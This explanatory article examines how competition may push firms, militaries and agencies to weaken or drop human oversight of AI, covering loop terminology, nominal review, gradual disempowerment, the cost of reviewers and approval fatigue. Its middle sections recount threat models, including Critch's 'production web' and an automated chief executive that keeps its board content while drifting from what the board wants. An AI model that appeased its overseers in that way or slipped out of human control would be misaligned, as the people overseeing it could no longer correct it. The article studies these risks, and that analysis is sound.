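# Competitive pressure on firms and states to remove human oversight of AI

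## What counts as human oversight, and who competes to do without it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's real ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Hospitals, banks, armies and welfare offices all rely on some version of it, and in many places the law requires it. It also takes time and wages. If an AI system reaches a decision in a second and a person needs ten minutes to check it, an organisation that drops the check can charge less or act faster than one that keeps it. The worry is that rivals who give up human control may take customers, resources or power from those who keep it (competitive displacement), until even organisations that value oversight feel unable to keep it. The broadest version of this worry is gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over society's institutions. How plausible these outcomes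 are depends on what counts as oversight, because an organisation can automate much of its work and still have a person in control, or assign someone to check decisions without anyone having real control over them.

### In, on and out of the loop

A lender might use an AI model to read each loan applicant's income and repayment history and recommend whether to approve the loan. If a clerk must review the file and sign before any money is paid out, the clerk is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action. If the model approves loans by itself but the clerk can watch the approvals and hold a payment, the clerk is on the loop. If the clerk can no longer watch or intervene, the clerk is out of the loop.

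When the clerk goes to lunch, lending stops under the signature rule but continues with the screen and the button. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this difference in causal terms. The process yields no decision without a person in the loop, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

The vocabulary of human oversight has long been used in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted armed robots by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input. The choice of oversight often depends on how quickly decisions must be made. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), having a person approve every action suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning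 a trajectory, while supervision suits cases where a person may decide too slowly.

Timing blurs the boundary. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes automated lending as on the loop so long as people can override decisions afterwards, which could mean before or after the loan is paid. If the lender holds each day's approvals overnight for a clerk to review, the clerk can still stop a bad loan, but an audit of last month's loans comes too late to do so. Baum and Laux count the audit as on-the-loop control too, though only over the process, since it can change next month's lending but not loans already paid.

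Upstart, an American marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". The payments-news outlet PYMNTS gave the share for the third quarter of 2025 as 91% in *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. The quoted wording covers only Upstart's own staff. Even if they don't handle individual loans, people there or at the banks may still watch the totals and adjust the limits, so the figure alone doesn't show that the whole system runs without human oversight.

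An organization may also take humans out of the loop without being forced to by a competitor. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described in-the-loop review as today's default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop supervision. One, from the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". A lender that drops human sign-off on loans after two good years may be responding to pressure from rivals, or it may have learned that its reviewers were catching no errors, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

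### Replacing labour, delegating decisions, removing the check

People use the word "automation" for at least three changes. A firm replaces labour when a machine does work that a person used to do. It delegates when it gives an AI system the authority to decide rather than only advise. It removes the human check when nobody can catch and correct the system's decisions any longer. If a lender uses a model to collect payslips and draft a recommendation, but a clerk still decides, the lender has replaced labour without delegating the decision.

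Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system the insurer uses in Australia for claims over food that spoils in a power cut. Seven AI agents, each with a narrow task, check the customer's cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. The last agent writes a summary, and a person then decides on the payment. The agents take less than five minutes to get from filing to that final review, and the whole claim takes between a few hours and a day, down from several days. Allianz has therefore automated most of the work while keeping the human check. Nearly all the remaining time falls at or after that check, so a manager seeking further savings would look there next.

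Allianz has gone further in Germany, where fully automated processing handled 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. This is delegation with some checking, since cases go to a human expert when the system is uncertain. Allianz uses the phrase "human in the loop" for both operations. In the Australian account, it means a professional who confirms each payout. In the later, company-wide account, it means designated people who monitor the AI and can step in, which most writers would call "on the loop". Both accounts are company publicity, and neither gives a figure for how often a person overrules the system.

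### When the signature outlasts the control

Suppose the lender's clerk signs 30 loans in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every fifteen minutes. Business grows, the lender hires nobody, and the clerk now signs 450 loans a day, or one a minute. The rules haven't changed, and the clerk is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no loan goes out without the clerk's signature. But the oversight has become nominal, meaning that it exists on paper and rarely changes an outcome.

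*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives four conditions for a real check: the person must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and a way to change the result. The hurried clerk lacks time, and a clerk who sees only a score, not the file behind it, lacks evidence however long the lender allows. The problem is worse with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, because they keep asking the user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

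The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a real case of this kind about lending in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that its business partners made the actual decisions. That was formally correct, but a German court had found that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that when the score plays such a determining role, producing it is already an automated decision, and that looking only at the bank's final act would create a way around the law.

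Oversight can also be real for some people and nominal for others in the same hiring process. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most believed their managers made the decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that, in practice, the tools often did. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score reads the "green" candidates carefully but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them.

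In war, cursory human review of AI output can get people killed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on accounts from 2024, describes officers who spent as little as twenty seconds checking an AI system's targeting output, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

One reason to keep a human signature that does so little is that it still has legal and public value. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the label "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and point out that some European data rights apply only to decisions made solely by machine, so adding a nominal human can exempt a system from them. They would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems, because a loan decision has no feedback path like the one between a robot's sensors and motors. That criticism of the metaphor is fair, but it doesn't affect the gate-and-switch test, which depends only on what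 happens when the person does nothing.

A low rate of overruling does not by itself prove that oversight is nominal, because a careful reviewer will seldom disagree with a model that is nearly always right. Examining the agreements is a better test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of them for rubber-stamping and requiring reviewers to write down a reason whether they agree or disagree. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that a poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

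### Levels of control

People can control a lending model by reading each file, but they can also act at other levels, and a lender can use more than one level at once.

| Level | What a person does at the lender | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | Approves or refuses each loan | Errors that a hurried reviewer misses |
| Samples | Rechecks one loan in fifty after the event | Most individual mistakes |
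| Limits and rules | Bars the model from lending above a set sum | Bad loans inside the limit |
| Goals | Decides how to weigh profit against fair access, and reviews yearly results | Harm that averages hide |
| Shutdown | Switches the model off | Everything before somebody notices |

The higher levels matter most where no person could keep up. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot intervene in time, but a person can set the brakes' sensitivity in advance and adjust it later. This kind of control costs far less per decision than having someone read each file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests combining levels according to the stakes, with a person approving individual cases only when they exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

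Not everyone accepts the higher levels of oversight as a substitute for reviewing individual decisions. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, counts neither spot checks nor system design as meaningful human involvement in a decision, because some people would then receive a decision that no human had considered. The disagreement is partly about whom oversight is for. An applicant who is refused a loan wants someone to look at that refusal, while a bank supervisor may care more that the lender can cap its losses and stop the model if something goes wrong. Competition is likely to put the most pressure on reviewing individual decisions, because the cost rises with every customer. A lender could give up that review and still keep firm control at the higher levels. But it would need to keep staff who can assess loans, or it would have to stop lending whenever it switched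 the model off.

### Markets, militaries and bureaucracies

Organisations compete in different ways, and the penalty for being slow or expensive differs too.

Firms compete for profit and, in the end, survival. A lender that takes two days to answer applications loses applicants to one that answers in two minutes. If that continues, its profits shrink, investors leave, and it closes or is sold. This usually happens gradually, and some firms escape it by charging more to customers who want to deal with a person.

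Militaries compete to win wars and to deter attacks. According to Human Rights Watch, autonomous weapons attract them by reducing the need for personnel, the danger to their own soldiers and response times. Losing can mean dead soldiers, lost territory or the end of a government, and a defeated state may not get another chance to adjust. Fear of losing can have the same effect as an actual defeat, because armies hide what they have and planners must guess how far the other side has gone.

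A public agency has no such rival, since people cannot take their tax returns to a competing tax office. Agencies do compete for public money, though, and they have backlogs to clear and ministers to satisfy. An agency that falls short may face a growing queue, a smaller budget, a scandal, or the transfer of its work to a contractor, but it can do badly for years and stay open. This weakens the comparison with markets. It also means that an agency that drops human review and makes worse decisions may lose nothing, because the people it serves cannot leave.

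### Why rivals might all end up with less oversight than they want

An externality is a harm that falls on somebody outside the decision that caused it. If a lender's model approves a loan that the borrower never repays, the lender loses money, so it has a reason to check approvals. If the model wrongly refuses a good applicant, the lender loses a little profit, while the applicant may lose a home. The lender will therefore tend to check refusals less than the applicant would like. The recruitment managers in the ICO's case study also skimped on checking refusals. Similarly, Human Rights Watch feared that using robots in war would spare soldiers but shift the burden of fighting onto civilians.

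In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each gain by betraying the other. Two lenders that both review every loan could face the same problem. If one drops the review, it answers faster and wins customers, so the other drops it too to win them back. Market shares return to where they started, but both lenders carry more bad loans. Each would prefer the old arrangement, but neither can return to it alone without losing customers again.

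This story is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain assumptions. If the clerks were catching almost nothing, both lenders have saved on wages and there is no dilemma. If the clerks caught enough bad loans to pay for themselves, neither lender had a reason to drop them. And if the harm falls on outsiders, such as refused applicants, both lenders may be happy with the result. Lenders in a true prisoner's dilemma should welcome a common rule that binds every competitor at once, but we should expect lenders to lobby against one if the harm falls on their applicants instead.

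A prisoner's dilemma becomes a race to the bottom when many rivals lower a standard in small steps to keep up with each other, and all end up worse off than if all had kept it. Human oversight of lending, for example, can erode without any lender deciding to abolish it. One lender might start having staff review only loans above £5,000. A competitor might then raise the threshold to £20,000, and a third might have staff review only the loans that its own model flags as doubtful.

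## Why might rivalry force organisations to hand control to AI?

A lender that stops reviewing small loans because a rival has stopped is making a choice, and its managers could choose differently. According to the competitive-displacement argument, that choice matters less and less over time. Lenders that keep paying for review shrink, and most of those left are the ones that gave it up. The argument needs five premises:

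1. AI comes to make some kinds of decision better, faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. A human check on those decisions gives up part of the gain.
3. At least one rival drops the check.
4. Organisations that keep the check lose ground, unless they drop it too.
5. Nothing outside the contest, such as a law, a tax, a boycott or an agreement among rivals, makes up for what they lose.

If all five conditions hold, human oversight shrinks across the whole field, even if every manager would have preferred to keep it. If one condition holds only in some parts of the field, oversight shrinks only in those parts. For instance, some customers might pay extra for human judgment, and oversight would then survive in their part of the market.

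### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest form of the argument. It says institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, that dependence ends, and Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate steering to weaken with it. They write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

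"Gradual Disempowerment" names four incentives for organisations to hand control to AI. The main one is competitive pressure. Firms give AI authority over investments and supplies because it decides faster and better, and firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind. The second is scalability asymmetries, since a lender can copy a model for the price of the computing, while a credit officer takes years to train. The third is governance gaps, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and using AI brings few equivalent costs. The fourth is anticipatory disinvestment, which means that firms and workers stop building skills they expect AI to take over. A lender that plans to automate its credit decisions in five years has little reason to train credit officers now, and by then it may have nobody who could check the model.

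Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanism. They cite earlier work for the claim that AI will make better and faster business decisions, but they give no citation or number for their next claim, that firms with strict oversight would probably suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage". A disadvantage of 1% of costs would have very different effects from one of 30%. They also overstate the governance gap when they place AI in a "regulatory vacuum", since Mitchell and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight.

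Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that owners will set AI systems up to act on their own because that is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this premise without stating it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that the pressure ratchets up. Once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up, and people lose control through many small decisions that each save time or money.

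### The production web

Critch (2021) presented the argument as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies start selling software that helps managers run a firm, and it soon proves able to do nearly all of the managers' work. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other because they negotiate faster than humans. Within a few years they have replaced almost all their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and formed a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

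Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. The firms move to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the web of firms too much to switch it off, and it slowly uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

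Critch then changed the details, but all the versions end the same way. In one, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up and regulators demand fuller reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Stopping one friend from going may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. By the same reasoning, persuading a single lender to keep its reviewers would achieve little, because another would remove its reviewers instead. Changing the terms on which all lenders compete might achieve more.

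A companion story about war shows how little protection a human in the loop may add. Two countries build systems to detect an attack and threaten total retaliation. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers watch the screens under standing orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A false alarm destroys everyone in both versions, because the officers cannot check the report and have orders to act on it.

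The stories show that the outcome is conceivable and needn't depend on any single bad actor, but not that it is likely, since Critch chose how strong the competition would be.

### Better by which measure?

Whether AI makes "better" decisions depends on what an organisation measures. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A system can try a vast number of strategies and keep whichever scores best, so it can become very good at reducing reported crime without necessarily preventing crime. People can fix such proxy measures for a while by noticing abuses and adding restrictions, but Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for human reasoning and to pass to systems trained by trial and error as well. In his scenario, a country that tries to stop the process falls behind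 economically and militarily.

Rivalry can reward firms for removing human oversight even when their decisions get worse, if they are judged by a misleading measure. Suppose investors judge two lenders by how many borrowers keep up their payments in the first year, and one lender replaces its clerk with a model trained on that measure. The model may approve people who will pay for a year and then default, a risk an experienced clerk might have noticed. That lender looks better and attracts the money, although its loans are worse. Investors can see the problem once the borrowers default. A misleading measure will last longer where the harm falls on outsiders, such as good applicants whom a model wrongly refuses.

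An organisation may also lose to a rival that still employs people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that human workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI acting alone. A lender whose clerks read every file, for example, would probably first face a competitor whose clerks formally keep their authority but accept all of the model's suggestions.

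### How much ground, and how fast?

A human check takes time on every decision but helps only when it catches an error, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the task. Earlier automation can also change whether it is worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it matters. If a lender automates nine in ten loan decisions, its clerks may become poor at judging the tenth. A fair test would then show that they catch very few errors, which would give the manager a good reason to remove them.

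Only one rival has to drop human oversight for the others to face pressure, and this is most likely in a crowded market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a related problem, in which each firm saves money by replacing workers but all firms lose sales because those workers have less to spend. In the model, over-automation is worst in fragmented industries with the most capable AI, not among dominant firms. The model covers layoffs rather than oversight, and it assumes identical firms in a single period. Its reasoning still applies where lax oversight harms a whole industry, because a small firm bears little of the harm it causes.

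Competitors can also lose ground slowly. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that it assumes firms always make the most efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may push back. Christiano raised a similar doubt in the comments, estimating that if one investor reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%, that investor's share will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding at equal returns gives a smaller loss, about a third, because the investor's wealth would have grown roughly 6,900-fold.

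A lender that gave up 4% of its growth rate to pay for human review could carry on for a very long time. But this holds only if oversight does no more than reduce profit. If review takes two days and applicants won't wait, the lender loses them this month. The argument that rivalry forces organisations to hand control to AI is therefore much stronger where customers or enemies respond to speed than where oversight only adds to the wage bill. Whether markets actually drive out slower firms is a separate empirical question.

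### Could an automated firm compete and still serve its owners?

Christiano's main reply to Critch was that the production web doesn't explain where the harm comes from. A fully automated firm that is aligned, meaning that its AI does what the shareholders want, can use the same software as its rivals, join the same trades and produce just as cheaply. Competition pushes the firm to produce and invest but doesn't determine how it uses the proceeds, so its AI would use them as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work to secure them. On this view, a firm that lets its owners die has badly misaligned AI, and the remedy is better alignment.

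Critch describes a hypothetical company whose board of directors oversees an automated chief executive. At first the board meets the AI regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each competing board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle.

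Christiano considered such an AI a central example of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. Another participant suggested that the two disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned all along.

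Christiano's reply weakens the story's ending more than its middle. The board's meetings are a form of human oversight, and an aligned firm might also hold fewer of them. The disagreement is over whether the board still needs those meetings, and a board that has stopped checking is badly placed to find out. Christiano conceded part of this, writing that many users would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do a good job, so commercial incentives may not produce safe levels of alignment.

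Serving shareholders is also a narrower goal than serving people. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. A refused loan applicant usually owns no shares in the lender.

### Taxes, capital and human demand

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people who lose their jobs must also lose their power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them. If AI still earns more than that, governments can tax its income at over 50% and give the money to people. Humans would have most of the spending power, so firms would keep making what humans want. Even if AI produced most films and news, people would choose what to watch. Davidson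 accepts that wealth and power could end up with very few people, but finds it hard to see how those few would lose control too, unless the AI was misaligned.

Some of the paper's authors replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people without wages would rely on the state far more than they do now. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a pensioner who loses their pension may be unable to earn a living. People also may not control money collected in their name. Britain's tax office still formally works for the King, but he has little say over the revenue. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. On human demand, the authors answered that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces the culture also shapes the demand.

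These objections are about who gets the proceeds of automation, and they barely address the pressure to remove human review. Davidson remarks that an owner could compete by letting AI earn as much as possible with no oversight. Davidson thus accepts most of the displacement argument but denies that its conclusion is bad. Human demand would protect oversight only if customers cared how a firm makes decisions, for instance if they chose a lender because a person reads their file.

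### What might push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that the society it describes slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have met with organised resistance, conflict and reversals. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect firms that grow rich on AI to spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion. But Jedlička is right to ask for the opposing pressures, because the net effect depends on them too. Jedlička doesn't measure them either, so the outcome remains uncertain.

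Governments are the most obvious counterweight to this pressure. A commenter on Critch's post noted in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over $54 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Because these powers are few and large, they could reach an agreement and accept large losses from being cautious while staying ahead of everyone else. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about laws that require human oversight, because they would be expensive and hard to enforce. AI systems could also use people as puppets, and an overseer who kept slowing things down would risk being replaced.

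Rivals may also have a selfish reason to want limits on each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that a state may look irresponsible if it turns down superior AI. It suggests that each state might still insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because a fully autonomous enemy force would be more dangerous than one under human command. A common rule would then appeal to both sides, if each could verify that the other was obeying it.

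### Does delegating a decision mean losing control of it?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can give up control of lower-level decisions without losing control at a higher level. A driver whose car brakes by itself in an emergency has delegated a decision and has better control of the journey as a result. Similarly, a lender's managers can let a model approve every loan and remain in control, provided that they can change the goals, see what the model is doing, correct it in time and cope with unexpected events.

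Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. In a response to *Gradual Disempowerment* that Mowshowitz quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz answers that no single group was in charge, but that institutions needed people's cooperation, and people could change or replace the ones that failed them badly enough. For example, bank clerks can restrain a bank by refusing an order or going on strike. If the bank no longer needs clerks, that restraint is gone, however well its managers control the AI model.

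An organisation that delegates decisions to AI keeps control in practice only if it can take those decisions back. A lender, for example, needs to keep staff who can assess loans. If those staff have left and customers expect an answer in two minutes, managers still have the legal right to switch the model off, but doing so might close the business. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the extreme case, in which nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking their collapse. Competition can make a firm dependent on AI without anyone deciding to give up control, because spare staff and manual backups cost money that a rival can save.

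### What each premise would need as evidence

Evidence for one premise gives little support to the others. Upstart's automated loans show that lenders can delegate many decisions, but not that lenders with human reviewers lost business as a result. Testing this properly would require following similar organisations with and without human review, and recording their losses as well as their savings.

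| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides better, faster or more cheaply | AI matches or beats people on final outcomes, including delayed harm and harm to outsiders | AI wins only on short-term measures |
| A human check gives up part of the gain | Trials in which adding a skilled reviewer with enough time makes results worse or costs more than it saves | Reviewers catch enough costly errors to pay for themselves |
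| Some rival drops the check | Firms or states remove working oversight and name a competitor's speed or price as the reason | Rivals keep it without being forced to, or drop it only where it caught nothing |
| Those who keep it lose ground or imitate | Similar organisations lose customers, funding or battles because they kept it | They hold their position for years, or charge more for human judgment |
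| Nothing outside the contest offsets the loss | Oversight keeps shrinking despite laws, liability and public opposition | A common rule, a tax or customer demand restores it and the organisations survive |

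## When does a human reviewer cost more than the errors caught?

Even a lender with no competitors would have to decide whether reading every loan file is worth a clerk's time. So whether a human check gives up part of the gain from AI, as the displacement argument assumes, depends partly on whether the reviewer costs more than the errors caught would have.

### The break-even rule

Let q be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, L the loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of reviewing one decision, including the cost of delay. On average, reviewing a decision prevents a loss of q × d × L, so review pays when

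q × d × L > c

Suppose that reviewing a loan application costs a lender $4: $3 for six minutes of a clerk's time and $1 for applicants who give up waiting. If the model is wrong on 2% of loans and the clerk catches half of those errors, the clerk stops one bad loan in every hundred files. Reviewing those hundred files costs $400, so review pays only if a bad loan costs the lender more than that.

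*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the simplest version of this rule, the cost-loss model, to Murphy (1977). The model assumes that the reviewer catches every fault, so review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a fault exceeds c/L, the cost of a review divided by the loss from an uncaught fault.

Real reviewers miss errors, and they also overrule good decisions. If f is the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision and M is the loss when that happens, review pays when

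q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × M

If the clerk turns down 1% of good loans and each lost customer costs $200, that adds $1.96 to the cost of every file and raises the break-even loss from $400 to $596. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) combines both kinds of mistake into one number, the chance that a decision is still wrong after review. If review doesn't lower the chance of a wrong decision, it loses money however expensive the errors are.

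### How better AI weakens the case for review

Suppose the lender's model improves and q falls to 0.2%. The clerk must then read a thousand files, at a cost of $4,000, to stop one bad loan, so the break-even loss rises to $4,000. If a bad loan costs the lender $2,000, the improvement takes review from earning $16 a file to losing $2. A sensible manager would now stop the reviews, even though the clerk is as skilled as before and no rival has appeared.

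That manager counts only the lender's own losses, including any fines or compensation. If each error also costs somebody outside the lender $5,000, a $4 review prevents $7 of harm on average, so it is worth doing overall even though it isn't worth the cost to the lender.

Better AI won't always remove the case for review, because organisations tend to give better systems bigger decisions. At an error rate of 0.2%, checking a business loan that could lose $50,000 prevents $50 of losses for $4. A lender also has to know that the error rate has fallen before it can justify dropping review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that an organisation can be 95% confident the error rate is below a threshold if it audits three divided by that threshold decisions and finds no errors. For a lender that loses $2,000 on a bad loan, review costs more than it saves once the error rate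 falls below 0.4%, so the lender needs to audit about 750 decisions without finding an error. If its auditors catch only half of the errors, it needs to audit about 1,500.

Lijo also models a worker who chooses how long to check each AI draft. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it means ten hours lost later. Checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the worker lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because the worker spends less time checking a better AI. Improvements in AI therefore make the work faster but not more accurate, until the worker stops checking. This result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time, and Lijo found that it does not hold exactly under other assumptions.

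### Why people become the slow step

A human check also limits how fast the whole process can run. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human work takes up a share h of the original process time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. The total speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, however large s becomes.

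Suppose a loan takes 100 minutes to process, including ten for a clerk to check it. Even if AI eliminates the other ninety, the loan still takes ten minutes, so the lender can become at most ten times faster. If the check takes only one of the 100 minutes, the limit is a hundred times faster. A rival with no human check has no such limit. The check also looks worse as the other steps speed up, because it takes a larger share of the total time. Once those steps take less than a minute, the ten-minute check grows from 10% of the total to more than 90%.

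In office work, the human share is often much larger than 10%. Lijo applies the law to GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI with professionals on tasks from their own jobs. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI draft. Reviewing every draft therefore limits the speedup to 3.7 times, even if the AI is instant and never wrong.

These limits assume that each step starts only after the previous one finishes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses chip design, notes that steps overlap in practice. Engineers can check one part of a design while the AI drafts the next, which shortens the total time without removing the check.

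A lender can also hire more clerks, which lets it handle more loans at once but doesn't speed up any single loan. Copying the model is cheap, but a clerk who spends six minutes on each file clears only 75 in a working day. A lender that grows from 750 applications a day to 7,500 therefore has to find and train 90 more clerks. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues more generally that better AI reduces the human effort per unit of output, but that doubling the output still doubles the effort as long as a person has to inspect it. Liang's main exception is work that a machine can check, such as code with good tests.

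If the lender doesn't hire fast enough, files pile up and each review costs more. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this as a queue. Waiting time grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time reviewers are busy. That factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. An extra minute on one file delays every file behind it, so c rises with the backlog. In the model, when the AI is producing the most, reviewers who want to keep total costs down check only the riskier drafts, and check even those less thoroughly.

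### What makes reviewers miss errors

So far the clerk has caught half of the errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that d tends to fall the longer people oversee a capable system. Their position paper includes no experiment, so the strength of the argument depends on the studies it cites.

One cause is that an AI agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. A 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code that passes its tests is correct.

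Monotony makes this worse. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports the remark and points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would profit if customers stopped checking them. People also miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A better model may therefore lower d as well as q.

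Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation failed or misled them, although they had the information to notice. In the break-even rule, this corresponds to a d of about 45%.

People also lose skills they stop using. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious tissue. In procedures without the AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study that measured such a loss directly. It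 cautions that the Polish study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. If doctors can lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months, a clerk who reads only AI summaries for two years may lose more.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues list are planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating staff, scheduling regular practice without AI, and having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Some of these work, but they take paid time, which raises c. A remedy is worth having only if it prevents more in losses than it costs. If 2% of loans are wrong and each error costs $2,000, raising d from 50% to 75% prevents another $10 of losses per loan, so the remedy must add less than $10 to the cost of each review. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that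 make them think harder.

### How often users of coding agents approve requests

Coding agents provide the best public data on review, because many of them ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate may only mean that most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they are willing to object when they have something they can judge.

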